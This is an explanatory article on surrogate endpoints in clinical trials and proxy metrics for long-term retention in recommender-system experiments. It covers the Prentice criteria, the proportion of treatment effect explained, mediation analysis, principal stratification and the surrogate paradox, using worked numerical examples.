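# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials and proxy metrics for long-term outcomes in recommender systems

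## What surrogate endpoints and proxy metrics are for

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because it is available sooner or is easier to take. For instance, a trial of a drug meant to prevent strokes may report how far the drug lowered patients' blood pressure. Companies that run large websites and apps use proxy metrics for the same reason. To judge whether a change to their product will keep people coming back for the next six months, they use a metric calculated from a week or two of clicks. In both cases, the substitution is useful only if treatments or product changes that improve the early measurement also tend to improve the later outcome, which is hard to establish.

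### Trials and their endpoints

In a randomised trial, investigators randomly assign people to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, so the two groups start out alike on average in both recorded and unrecorded traits. If one group then fares better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the reason. The treatment effect is the average change the treatment causes in an outcome. If 10 in 1,000 patients on placebo have a stroke and 8 in 1,000 on the drug do, the estimated effect is 2 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients.

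Investigators judge a clinical trial by measurements called endpoints. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to patients in itself, namely how they feel, function or survive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Investigators expect the surrogate to predict a benefit to patients, but it is not itself that benefit.

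Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate endpoint. Patients take tablets to lower it because they want to avoid strokes and heart attacks, and few can feel the difference between a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 150 and one of 145. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, call it the closest thing the field has to a gold standard.

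Tumour shrinkage has a more mixed reputation as a stand-in for survival. Cancer trials usually report it as a response rate, which *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) defines as the share of patients whose tumours shrink by 30% or more. Response rate was the main endpoint for 134 of the 392 FDA cancer-drug approvals that the paper counted between 2006 and early 2023.

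Surrogates are also common outside cancer. Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as the primary outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for writing up such trials.

### Why investigators substitute

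The obvious reason to use a surrogate or proxy is that the outcome of interest can take a long time to observe. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials of blood-pressure drugs, with 344,716 participants and a median follow-up of a little over four years. Blood pressure responds much faster. One trial that Manyara and colleagues use as an illustration compared its groups two months after randomisation.

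Rarity matters as much as delay. By the end of follow-up only 4.0% of the participants in the pooled trials had had a stroke, and a drop of 5 mmHg in systolic pressure cut the risk by 13%. A trial of such a drug therefore has to tell a stroke rate of about 4.0% from one of about 3.5%. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm, if the trial is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

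n ≈ 2(z + 0.84)² ω / τ²

where τ is the size of the effect, ω is the variance of the outcome from person to person, and z is the threshold for statistical significance, by convention 1.96. With that convention the right-hand side comes to about 16ω/τ². Systolic pressure in the pooled trials had a standard deviation of about 20 mmHg, so a trial looking for a 5 mmHg difference in pressure needs roughly 250 people per arm. A trial looking for the matching difference in strokes needs more than 20,000, and needs them for four years.

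The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial needs many more patients if something dilutes the effect. The FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018) describes two ways this happens with survival in cancer trials. Survival figures include deaths from causes other than cancer, and patients in the control group may switch to the new drug or go on to other therapies. Tumour response can be detected sooner and in smaller samples, and investigators can attribute the shrinkage to the drug rather than to the natural course of the disease. However, the guidance also notes that response may not always correlate with survival.

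Fewer patients and shorter follow-up also make a trial cheaper, and in some diseases waiting for clinical outcomes would be unethical. But even with a good surrogate, a small, short trial gives less information about harms, as Manyara and colleagues note, because side effects that are uncommon or slow to develop may not appear before it ends.

### The same problem on an online platform

A recommender system is software that selects videos, posts or products for each person from a catalogue too large to browse, and ranks them. Companies constantly change these systems, for example by adjusting how much weight the ranking formula gives to a click or by making more room for unfamiliar topics. To find out whether a change helps, a company runs a randomised trial called an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the current version or the changed one and compares the groups.

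A company's north star metric is the long-term outcome it ultimately wants to improve. This is often retention, meaning whether or how often people keep coming back. A subscription service may count renewals, and a social network may count daily active users, the number of people who use it on a given day. A proxy metric is a short-term measurement the company uses to judge how a change affects the long-term outcome.

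In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The problem they use as a model for the rest is predicting how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect daily active users over six months, given seven days of clicks, likes, comments, return visits and similar behaviour. An oncologist faces the same problem when using an early scan to predict how a new drug will affect survival.

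Seven days is a realistic figure. Most tests in the industry run for two weeks or less, according to *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019), which compared practice at thirteen organisations. Sigerson and colleagues put the typical range at three days to three months. A social network may be able to finish a test in under a week, whereas a travel site has to wait much longer for its customers to book anything. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, but they cannot do so routinely. A platform with over ten million monthly users runs from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A long test occupies users who are needed for other tests, and if the new version is better, the control group goes without it until the test ends.

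Small effects also make long-term outcomes hard to measure, and in some companies this is a bigger problem than delay. A subscription service can see at the end of a test which members have stayed. But *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), a Netflix study that uses the sample-size formula given above, reports that most product changes move retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. If 90% of subscribers renew and a better ranking would raise this by a tenth of a percentage point, the formula gives about 1.4 million subscribers in each arm. Viewing behaviour usually responds more strongly, relative to its noise, so a much smaller test can detect a change in it.

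The early readings of a north star metric can also differ from the later ones. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) attributes this to novelty wearing off, users learning, and the system learning from what users do. It therefore describes the ideal proxy as one that is sensitive in the short term and accurately predicts the long-term effect on the north star. In its data, however, the more sensitive proxies were worse at detecting movements in the long-term north star.

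Technology companies could draw on earlier work in medicine and economics. Serious discussion of how to validate a surrogate began in the late 1980s, partly, according to Lassere and colleagues, because trials of AIDS drugs needed measurements that would predict the course of the disease. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for when a test of a drug's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of its effect on the true endpoint. Economists studying social programmes also had to wait for long-term outcomes. In a 2019 working paper, published in final form in 2026, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang showed how to combine several short-term outcomes into a single prediction, the surrogate index. Researchers at technology companies cite both Prentice and Athey. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google,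 traces its subject from Prentice through Athey to work on recommender systems. It gives as examples CD4 white blood cell counts as a surrogate for death from AIDS, and the diversity of what people consume as a proxy for how often they visit in the long run.

### Notation

Four letters cover both settings.

| Symbol | Meaning | Blood-pressure trial | Ranking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | treatment: 1 for people who get it, 0 for the rest | drug or placebo | new or current ranking |
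| S | surrogate endpoint or proxy metric | systolic pressure at two months | behaviour in the first seven days |
| Y | long-term outcome | stroke within four years | activity over six months |
| X | baseline traits, recorded before treatment | age, earlier strokes, starting pressure | past activity, country, device |

In a randomised trial, the treatment effect on the outcome is E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0], the average of Y among treated people minus its average among the rest. The effect on the surrogate is the same expression with S in place of Y. A short trial gives the effect on S, but the investigators want to know the effect on Y.

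People use a surrogate in the hope that the treatment Z changes the surrogate S, which in turn changes the outcome Y. For example, a drug lowers blood pressure, and the lower pressure prevents strokes. Or a new ranking introduces people to topics they did not know they liked, and their wider interests give them more reasons to return. S is then a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. The baseline traits X are not part of this chain but may influence both S and Y.

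Treatments seldom affect the outcome only through the surrogate. A drug may affect the heart independently of blood pressure, and a ranking may increase clicks while gradually frustrating users. The FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* says that therapies that improved a validated surrogate in one setting have proved useless or harmful in another, usually because they had additional effects that the surrogate did not measure. The surrogacy assumption, which goes back to Prentice's criteria, rules out effects on the outcome that bypass the surrogate.

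### Predicting a person's outcome and predicting a treatment's effect

People who propose a surrogate often conflate two claims. The first is that the surrogate S predicts who will do well. For example, patients with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, and users who explore more topics are more likely to still be using the service in six months. The second is that a treatment's effect on S predicts its effect on the outcome Y, so that drugs which lower blood pressure more also prevent more strokes. Statisticians call the relation between S and Y across people the individual-level association, and the relation between treatment effects on S and on Y across trials the trial-level association. Manyara and colleagues want validation to show both.

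Parathyroid hormone and systolic blood pressure have been justified as surrogate endpoints with different kinds of evidence. A set of trials used a fall of 30% or more in parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium in the blood, as the main endpoint. The investigators cited observational studies in which patients with very high levels of the hormone had more deaths, cardiovascular events and fractures than patients with moderate levels. These studies are good evidence that the hormone identifies patients at higher risk, but they don't show whether lowering it would help those patients. For systolic blood pressure, there is evidence about the effect of treatment. In a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, the reduction in strokes and in deaths was proportional to the reduction in pressure that the treatment achieved.

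*Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* treats the patient-level association as a test of the surrogate as a prognostic factor, and the trial-level association as the main requirement for replacing the endpoint with the surrogate. The trial-level association between tumour response and overall survival is usually weak or moderate. An oncologist may therefore be right to see a shrinking tumour as a hopeful sign for a patient and still have little reason to conclude that a drug which shrinks more tumours will lengthen lives.

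On a platform, the most likely reason for such a gap is that some people have more time. Sigerson and colleagues observe that active users engage more now and stay longer partly because of traits such as free time. A ranking algorithm doesn't change how much free time people have. In an invented example, half of a platform's users have plenty of leisure, watch ten topics a week, and have an 80% chance of still visiting in six months. The other half are busy, watch four topics, and have a 40% chance. Across users, each extra topic is associated with almost seven more percentage points of retention. If a new ranking adds two topics to everyone's week, an analyst who relies on this pattern will forecast a gain of about 13 points, but the actual gain will be zero if leisure alone determines who stays.

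Leisure is a confounder here because it affects both how many topics people watch and whether they stay, so the two are correlated without either causing the other. An A/B test that randomises the ranking gives a sound estimate of the ranking's effect on topics, but it does not remove this confounding. How many topics each person watches is not randomised, so a comparison between users who watched many and users who watched few is still observational, even though the data come from an experiment.

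## The Prentice criteria and the assumption that the whole effect passes through the surrogate

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter definition of a surrogate than many statisticians used at the time. They accepted a measurement as a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome of interest. Investigators use surrogates to compare treatments, so Prentice asked when comparing treatments on the surrogate can replace comparing them on the outcome.

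Prentice defined surrogates in terms of significance tests. A significance test rejects a null hypothesis, here that the treatment makes no difference, if the data would be very unlikely under it. Prentice calls S a surrogate for Y if a test of the null hypothesis that treatment has no effect on S is also a valid test of the null hypothesis that it has no effect on Y. A drug must therefore change Y if and only if it changes S.

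This is only a yes-or-no link. Prentice considered requiring information about the size of the effect on Y, but judged the qualitative version much easier to apply. The definition also ties each surrogate to particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when investigators compare two drugs for high blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when they compare two cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, the number of topics people watch might be a useful surrogate for comparing two ways of mixing unfamiliar videos into a feed, but useless for comparing two notification schedules.

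### The four criteria

Prentice turned the definition into operational criteria that investigators can check against data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four of them, with f for a probability distribution:

1. Treatment affects the outcome: f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y).
2. Treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y).
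4. Given the surrogate, the outcome is independent of treatment: f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S).

Ordinary significance tests can establish that treatment Z affects S and Y and that S predicts Y. The last criterion, the surrogacy assumption, is more demanding. It requires that a patient on the drug and a patient on placebo with the same value of S have the same distribution of Y. Analysts often state the assumption for people with the same baseline traits X, as f(Y | S, Z, X) = f(Y | S, X).

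To see how the assumption connects the two tests, split each arm of a trial by the value of S. The chance of survival in an arm is

P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

where the sum runs over the possible values s. Under the surrogacy assumption Z drops out of the first factor. Treatment can then change survival only by changing how many patients have each value of S, and if it leaves those proportions alone, survival stays where it was.

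Suppose that a surrogate is either good or poor, and that a drug raises the share of patients with a good one from 0.4 to 0.6. Survival is 0.8 with a good surrogate and 0.3 with a poor one, in both arms. With 1,000 patients per arm the results look like this:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Good surrogate | 400 patients, 320 survive | 600 patients, 480 survive |
| Poor surrogate | 600 patients, 180 survive | 400 patients, 120 survive |
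| All patients | 500 survive | 600 survive |

Survival rises from 0.50 to 0.60, although within each row the drug makes no difference. When S has only two values, the effect on survival is the product of two differences:

[P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × [P(S = 1 | Z = 1) − P(S = 1 | Z = 0)]

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Neither factor is zero, so a drug that changes this surrogate has to change survival. We can also use the formula to forecast the effect of a new drug. If the new drug raised the share with a good surrogate from 0.4 to 0.5, and the same survival rates of 0.8 and 0.3 applied, survival would rise by 5 percentage points.

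When S has more than two values, the four criteria no longer guarantee that S meets the definition. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a case with three levels of S, at which the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients whichever treatment they receive. Treatment reduces the share of patients at the middle level from 60% to 20%, moving half of those who leave it up and half down. Treatment therefore changes S, and S predicts Y, but the outcome occurs in 56% of patients in both arms. Prentice had foreseen such exact cancellation and excluded it with a further condition, which he thought would usually be harmless. The condition matters more for a proxy metric with many levels, such as hours watched, if a new ranking makes some people heavier users and drives others away.

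### No path around the surrogate

Suppose the drug in the example also has a toxic effect that bypasses the surrogate and lowers survival by 5 percentage points at every value of S. Survival on the drug is then 0.75 with a good surrogate, 0.25 with a poor one, and 0.55 overall. Investigators who measured only the surrogate would expect a gain of 10 points, but the actual gain would be 5. If the toxic effect were larger than 10 points, the drug would reduce overall survival while improving the surrogate.

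Prentice applied this condition to the surrogates proposed at the time. For tumour response to be a surrogate for survival, the death rate among patients whose tumours disappear must be the same on every treatment. That fails if one treatment has life-threatening side effects, or if the treatments act differently on disease elsewhere in the body. The death rate must also be the same on every treatment among patients whose tumours do not disappear. It may not be, because one drug may partly shrink many of those tumours and another may not. A cruder measurement of S leaves more room for such differences.

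Prentice's colleagues in Seattle studied whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could stand in for death from the disease in trials of mammography. For this to work, screening must make no difference to the risk of dying either among women without the diagnosis or among women with it. The first condition requires a definition of "advanced" broad enough to include nearly every dangerous tumour. The second requires a definition narrow enough that the tumours it includes are equally deadly in screened and unscreened women. Broadening the definition to meet the first condition therefore makes the second harder to meet.

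A patient's past risk factor levels can also affect the outcome independently of the surrogate's current value. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large American study of heart disease, the intervention group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease did not appear. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to bring its full benefit and may never make up for the earlier damage. A man whose blood pressure has just fallen to 130 may therefore be at higher risk than a man whose pressure has always been 130. For these reasons, Prentice called himself "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogate endpoints.

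### No hidden common cause

Even if nothing bypasses the surrogate, people's unrecorded traits can make the assumption fail. In another invented trial, half of each arm of 1,000 patients is robust and half frail, and nobody records which. Robust patients are more likely to have a good surrogate (70% on placebo, 90% on the drug) than frail patients (10% and 30%). A frail patient without a good surrogate has a 10% chance of survival. A good surrogate adds 40 percentage points, and being robust adds another 40. The drug affects survival only through the surrogate.

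As before, the share with a good surrogate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Survival rises from 0.46 to 0.54, which is the 20-point change in the surrogate times its true effect of 0.4. But the groups that the investigators can see look like this:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a good surrogate | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Survival with a poor surrogate | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Share robust among those with a good surrogate | 87.5% | 75% |
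| Share robust among those with a poor surrogate | 25% | 12.5% |

The drug is not harmful, even though patients on it do 5 points worse than those on placebo within each surrogate group. On placebo, a patient usually has to be robust to have a good surrogate, whereas the drug brings many frail patients into that group. The patients who still have a poor surrogate on the drug are especially frail. Randomisation made the two arms alike overall, but the investigators lose that balance when they group patients by something that happened after treatment began.

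The hidden trait also inflates the forecast, just as leisure inflated the forecast for the ranking that added topics. In the placebo arm, survival is 65 points higher among patients with a good surrogate than among those with a poor one. The forecast based on that difference is a gain of 13 points, but the real gain is 8.

The surrogacy assumption therefore requires that Z have no direct path to Y and that S and Y have no unmeasured common cause, unless two violations cancel. Suppose the drug in this trial also had a direct benefit of 5 points for every patient. Survival would then be 0.85 with a good surrogate and 0.20 with a poor one in both arms, and all four criteria would hold exactly, yet only 8 of the drug's 13 points would pass through the surrogate. A second drug with the same effect on the surrogate but no direct benefit would improve survival by only 8 points, while anyone relying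 on the validation would expect 13. Prentice thought that data alone would not usually settle whether the assumption holds, and that investigators would also need biological reasons to believe it.

### A non-significant result does not validate a surrogate

Analysts check the surrogacy assumption in a trial that recorded both S and Y by estimating the effect of treatment on Y after adjusting for S and testing whether that effect differs from zero. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, described how to do this for a yes-or-no outcome. Their procedure first tests whether the treatment effect differs between levels of S, since a significant difference already counts against the assumption. If the difference is not significant, the analyst fits a model with a single treatment effect and tests whether that effect is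 zero.

They applied it to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. The estimated effect on the log odds of such an event was −0.261 (standard error 0.122), a reduction in the odds of about 23%. After adjustment for cholesterol one year into the trial, the estimate shrank to −0.131 (standard error 0.134), a reduction of about 12%. The adjusted effect was not statistically significant (P = 0.3). Freedman and colleagues concluded that the data were consistent with cholesterol being a surrogate.

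That conclusion is weak, as they acknowledged. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect of roughly −0.39 to 0.13. This range includes zero, so the drug may work entirely through cholesterol, but it also includes remaining effects as large as the original estimate. Freedman and colleagues therefore tested the difference between the estimates before and after adjustment. Adjustment had shrunk the effect by more than chance would readily explain (P = 0.024), so cholesterol accounts for at least some of the benefit, but how much remained unclear. A significance test can give good evidence that an effect exists, but a nonsignificant result may only mean that the trial was too small. A surrogate that violates the criteria is therefore more likely to pass in a smaller trial. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological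 disease*, conclude that the criteria may serve to reject poor surrogates, given enough data, but can never truly validate a good one.

Measurement error has the opposite effect. One cholesterol reading is an imperfect guide to a man's usual level, and a reading at one year is an imperfect guide to his level over the next six. Freedman and colleagues point out that adjusting for such a reading would leave some treatment effect even if the treatment worked entirely through cholesterol. A large trial could therefore reject a sound surrogate because investigators had measured it badly. The same problem arises when a week of clicks is used to measure someone's habits.

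### The proportion of the treatment effect explained

Since a test of "all or nothing" tells so little, Freedman and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. Write β for the effect of treatment on the outcome, and β_S for the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. The proportion of treatment effect explained is

PTE = 1 − β_S / β

The proportion is 1 if the surrogacy assumption holds, because β_S is then zero, and 0 if adjusting for the surrogate doesn't change the estimated treatment effect. For cholestyramine it was 1 − 0.131/0.261, or 0.50, which suggests that cholesterol explained half the benefit.

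The 95% confidence interval, however, ran from 0.07 to 5.91. The proportion is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, and it becomes wildly unstable when the effect in the denominator is not far from zero. In this trial the effect was a little over two standard errors from zero, enough for significance but not for a useful ratio. Freedman and colleagues wanted the lower end of the interval to lie above 0.5 or 0.75, so that an investigator could state that the surrogate explains at least half, or three quarters, of the effect. They calculated the chance of reaching those marks with a perfect surrogate, for an adjusted and an unadjusted estimate about as closely correlated as in the cholesterol trial:

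| Treatment effect, in standard errors | Chance of showing at least half | Chance of showing at least three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The cholestyramine trial would have needed about three and a half times as many men for the treatment effect to reach four standard errors. Buyse and Molenberghs call treatment effects of that strength rare. Validating a surrogate therefore takes a far larger trial than testing the drug on the outcome itself, even though people want surrogates so that they can run smaller trials.

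The word "proportion" is also misleading, because the number can be below 0 or above 1. In the example of the slightly toxic drug, survival rises by 5 points overall, but patients on the drug do 5 points worse at each level of the surrogate. The formula gives 1 − (−0.05/0.05) = 2, so the surrogate "explains" 200% of the benefit. If a drug worsened the surrogate and helped patients by some other route, the proportion would be negative.

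Agniel, Parast and Hejblum (2020), in *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers*, use a modern version that does not depend on a particular regression model and can handle many surrogates at once. They compare treated and untreated people at the same values of S and X, average the differences over everyone in the study, and use the result in place of β_S. Their proportion also stays between 0 and 1 only if the remaining effect points the same way as the total effect and the treatment shifts the surrogates towards values that go with better outcomes.

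The share of an effect that a surrogate explains depends even on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds. They concede that the choice between the two scales is often somewhat arbitrary.

The most damaging problem is that the formula adjusts for S, which the treatment has already influenced. In the trial with robust and frail patients, the drug works entirely through the surrogate, yet the formula gives 1 + 0.05/0.08, or about 1.6, instead of 1. If the drug also has a direct benefit of 5 points, the formula gives exactly 1, although only 62% of the effect passes through the surrogate. Enrolling more patients would narrow the confidence intervals but would not remove this bias.

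### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis tackles this problem by defining the effect through the surrogate without reference to any regression. Let S(1) be the value that a person's surrogate would take on the drug and S(0) the value it would take on placebo. Let Y(1, S(0)) be the outcome the same person would have on the drug if the surrogate nevertheless stayed at its placebo value. The average treatment effect then splits into two parts:

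- indirect effect = E[Y(1, S(1))] − E[Y(1, S(0))]
- direct effect = E[Y(1, S(0))] − E[Y(0, S(0))]

The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when everyone takes the drug and only the surrogate changes, while the direct effect is the change when the surrogate stays fixed and only the drug changes. The measure of surrogacy is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. For the drug with a direct benefit of 5 points, this gives the correct proportion, 8/13 or 0.62.

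Nobody ever observes Y(1, S(0)), because a patient who takes the drug has the surrogate value S(1). To estimate the average of Y(1, S(0)), analysts must assume that they have recorded or modelled every common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. In the invented trial, that would require a record of which patients were frail. Mediation analysis therefore still needs the assumption about common causes, but it makes that assumption explicit and does not require the direct effect to be zero.

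A recent application concerns prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use to monitor prostate cancer. In *Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis*, Le Coent, Legrand and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a trial of about 1,400 men at 117 centres. All the men had radiotherapy and a short course of treatment to suppress male hormones, which half of them continued for another 24 months. After five years, 46.4% of the men on the longer treatment were alive without a recurrence, compared with 28.1% of the others. The investigators had measured PSA eight to ten times per man on average, so Le Coent and colleagues could model how it changed over time together with the risk of recurrence or death.

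They tried two features of that course as surrogates. The current level of PSA accounted for an estimated 47% of the treatment effect at one year, 56% at three years and 76% at five. The slope, or how fast PSA was rising or falling, accounted for only about 3%, even though it was significantly associated with the outcome. A significant association therefore proves little about surrogacy. "PSA" is also too vague a description of a surrogate, because two summaries of the same blood tests can differ this much.

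Even the level of PSA falls short of the usual threshold, which Le Coent and colleagues put at 80%, though they note that nobody has agreed on one. There are reasons to discount the estimates further. The outcome counted a "biochemical failure" as a recurrence, and doctors diagnose that largely from three consecutive rises in PSA or a level above 4 ng/mL. Such failures made up 54% of the events in one arm and 62% in the other, so to a large extent PSA was being used to predict later PSA results. The five-year estimate is the least reliable, because Le Coent and colleagues advise against calculating the proportion close to the end of follow-up, and they had cut off their data at five years. In their simulations of a single trial without variation between centres, 95% confidence intervals contained the true proportion 92% of the time at the earliest time point but only 62% at the latest.

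The analysis also assumes that the recorded traits (tumour grade and stage) and the model's allowance for differences between individuals capture everything that influences both PSA and recurrence. It is more careful than an earlier study of men with metastatic cancer, which compared the coefficients of survival models with and without PSA, as Freedman and colleagues had done. But both studies rely on a version of this assumption, which randomisation does not support and the trial data cannot confirm.

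### Principal stratification

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed another solution in 2002. They objected to outcomes such as Y(1, S(0)), which no investigator in the trial could have brought about, and instead grouped people by how their surrogate would respond to each treatment. If the surrogate is either good or poor, there are four groups, which they called principal strata: people whose surrogate would be good on either treatment, people whose surrogate would be poor on either, people for whom the drug would change it from poor to good, and people for whom the drug would change it from good to poor. Treatment cannot move anyone between strata, because a stratum describes both possible responses and so is fixed, like age at the start of the trial. Comparing drug and placebo within a stratum therefore compares people of the same kind.

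Frangakis and Rubin's main requirement for a surrogate is causal necessity, which means that treatment can change the outcome only if it changes the surrogate. Among people whose surrogate would be the same on the drug or the placebo, both must lead to the same results. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, report that Frangakis and Rubin also wanted the surrogate to predict the outcome well in a future study that measures only the surrogate. However, Frangakis and Rubin's formal definition of a "principal surrogate" is based on causal necessity.

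If the drug in the first worked example never makes anyone's surrogate worse, then 40% of patients would have a good surrogate on either treatment, 40% would have a poor one on either, and 20% would have a good one only on the drug. Under causal necessity, the whole 10-point gain in survival comes from that last 20%, so their survival rate must rise by 50 points.

In the trial with robust and frail patients, causal necessity correctly distinguishes a drug that acts only through the surrogate from one that also has a direct benefit, while the surrogacy assumption gets both cases wrong. When the drug acts only through the surrogate, causal necessity holds, but the surrogacy assumption fails because of the hidden trait. When the drug also has a direct benefit, the surrogacy assumption holds by coincidence, and causal necessity fails because people whose surrogate never changes still gain 5 points.

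Nobody can tell from the trial data which stratum a patient belongs to. Of the 600 patients with a good surrogate on the drug in the first example, 400 would have had one anyway and 200 have one only because of the drug. Analysts need further assumptions to estimate anything within a stratum, such as that the drug never makes the surrogate worse.

A deeper objection, from Pearl (2011) in *Principal Stratification*, is that this framework defines a direct effect only for people whose surrogate the treatment leaves unchanged. If a drug lowers everybody's blood pressure a little, there are no such people, and investigators cannot use the framework to ask what else the drug does. Pearl adds that principal surrogacy concerns only the study at hand, in which investigators have already seen both S and Y, whereas the purpose of a surrogate is to predict under new conditions. Passing the test is neither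 necessary nor sufficient for a variable to be a good predictor. Rubin, by contrast, regarded direct and indirect effects as "generally ill-defined and often more deceptive than helpful".

Pearl's argument is stronger for surrogates, because causal necessity alone does not help predict the effect of the next drug. But Rubin's doubt has some merit for variables that nobody can set. It is reasonably clear what it would mean to hold a patient's blood pressure at its placebo value, since doctors have other drugs for that, but much less clear what it would mean to hold fixed the number of topics a person chooses to watch.

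### Causal effects and causal association

Marshall Joffe and Tom Greene sorted these methods into two families in 2009, and Weir and Taylor use their division to organise the field. In the causal-effects approach, investigators combine the effect of treatment on the surrogate S with the effect of S on the outcome Y. They need to know how changing S would affect Y, so they have to account for every common cause of the two. The Prentice criteria, the proportion explained and mediation analysis belong to this family. In the causal-association approach, investigators measure how closely the effect of treatment on S is associated with its effect on Y, and use the first to predict the second, whether or not S causes Y. The main example is comparing treatment effects across many trials.

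Joffe and Greene placed principal surrogacy in the causal-association family because it relates the effect on S to the effect on Y in the same people. Le Coent and colleagues cite the same classification but group principal stratification with mediation analysis as a method that identifies causal effects. Joffe and Greene's placement is more useful because principal stratification does not use any effect of S on Y.

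The division matters because a good surrogate need not be a mediator. MacCormick and colleagues study cerebral malaria, in which doctors can see damage in the retina through the pupil but cannot easily see the brain. The retina does not transmit the disease to the brain, but if the same process injures both, a treatment that halts it may improve both. The retina could then be a useful guide to the treatment's effect on the brain. Such a marker would probably fail the Prentice criteria, because it may not capture everything the treatment does to the brain. A platform's equivalent might be a survey question about satisfaction. Answering it does not make users return, but a ranking they like better may raise both their answers and their return visits.

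The causal-association approach needs many trials, because each trial supplies only one pair of average effects on S and Y. A mediation analysis can use a single trial if the analyst assumes there are no unmeasured common causes. According to Weir and Taylor, oncologists have mostly taken the causal-association approach and vaccine researchers the causal-effects approach. *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Ensor, Lee and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 88 methodological papers and judged mediation and principal stratification the most appropriate in theory, because they can validate a surrogate on a causal basis. It found methods that pool many trials preferable in practice, mainly because they are easier to compute and interpret.

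## How a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome

A treatment can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome, even when the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia called this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) and showed that it can occur with surrogates that meet formal definitions such as principal surrogacy. So investigators who would accept a poor estimate of how much a drug helps still can't assume that such a surrogate will show whether the drug helps or harms.

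Chen and colleagues defined the surrogate paradox in terms of causal effects. Later writers also use the term when investigators know only that people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, which is the more common situation.

### Three ways the direction can reverse

The biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele set out three explanations for the paradox in 2013. The most familiar is harm that bypasses the surrogate. The drug in the first worked example raised the share of patients with a good surrogate from 0.4 to 0.6, and so raised survival from 0.50 to 0.60. Suppose it also has a toxic effect that lowers survival by 0.15 at every value of the surrogate. Survival on the drug is then 0.65 with a good surrogate and 0.15 with a poor one, which makes 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.45 overall. The drug costs 50 lives per 1,000 patients. Yet in both arms, patients with a good surrogate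 are 50 percentage points more likely to survive than those with a poor one, so the surrogate looks excellent. If a change in S has the same effect on everyone, then

effect on Y = (effect on S) × (effect of one unit of S on Y) + direct effect

and the result is negative whenever the direct harm is larger than the product. A surrogate that only weakly affects the outcome is therefore risky, because even a mild side effect can outweigh the benefit.

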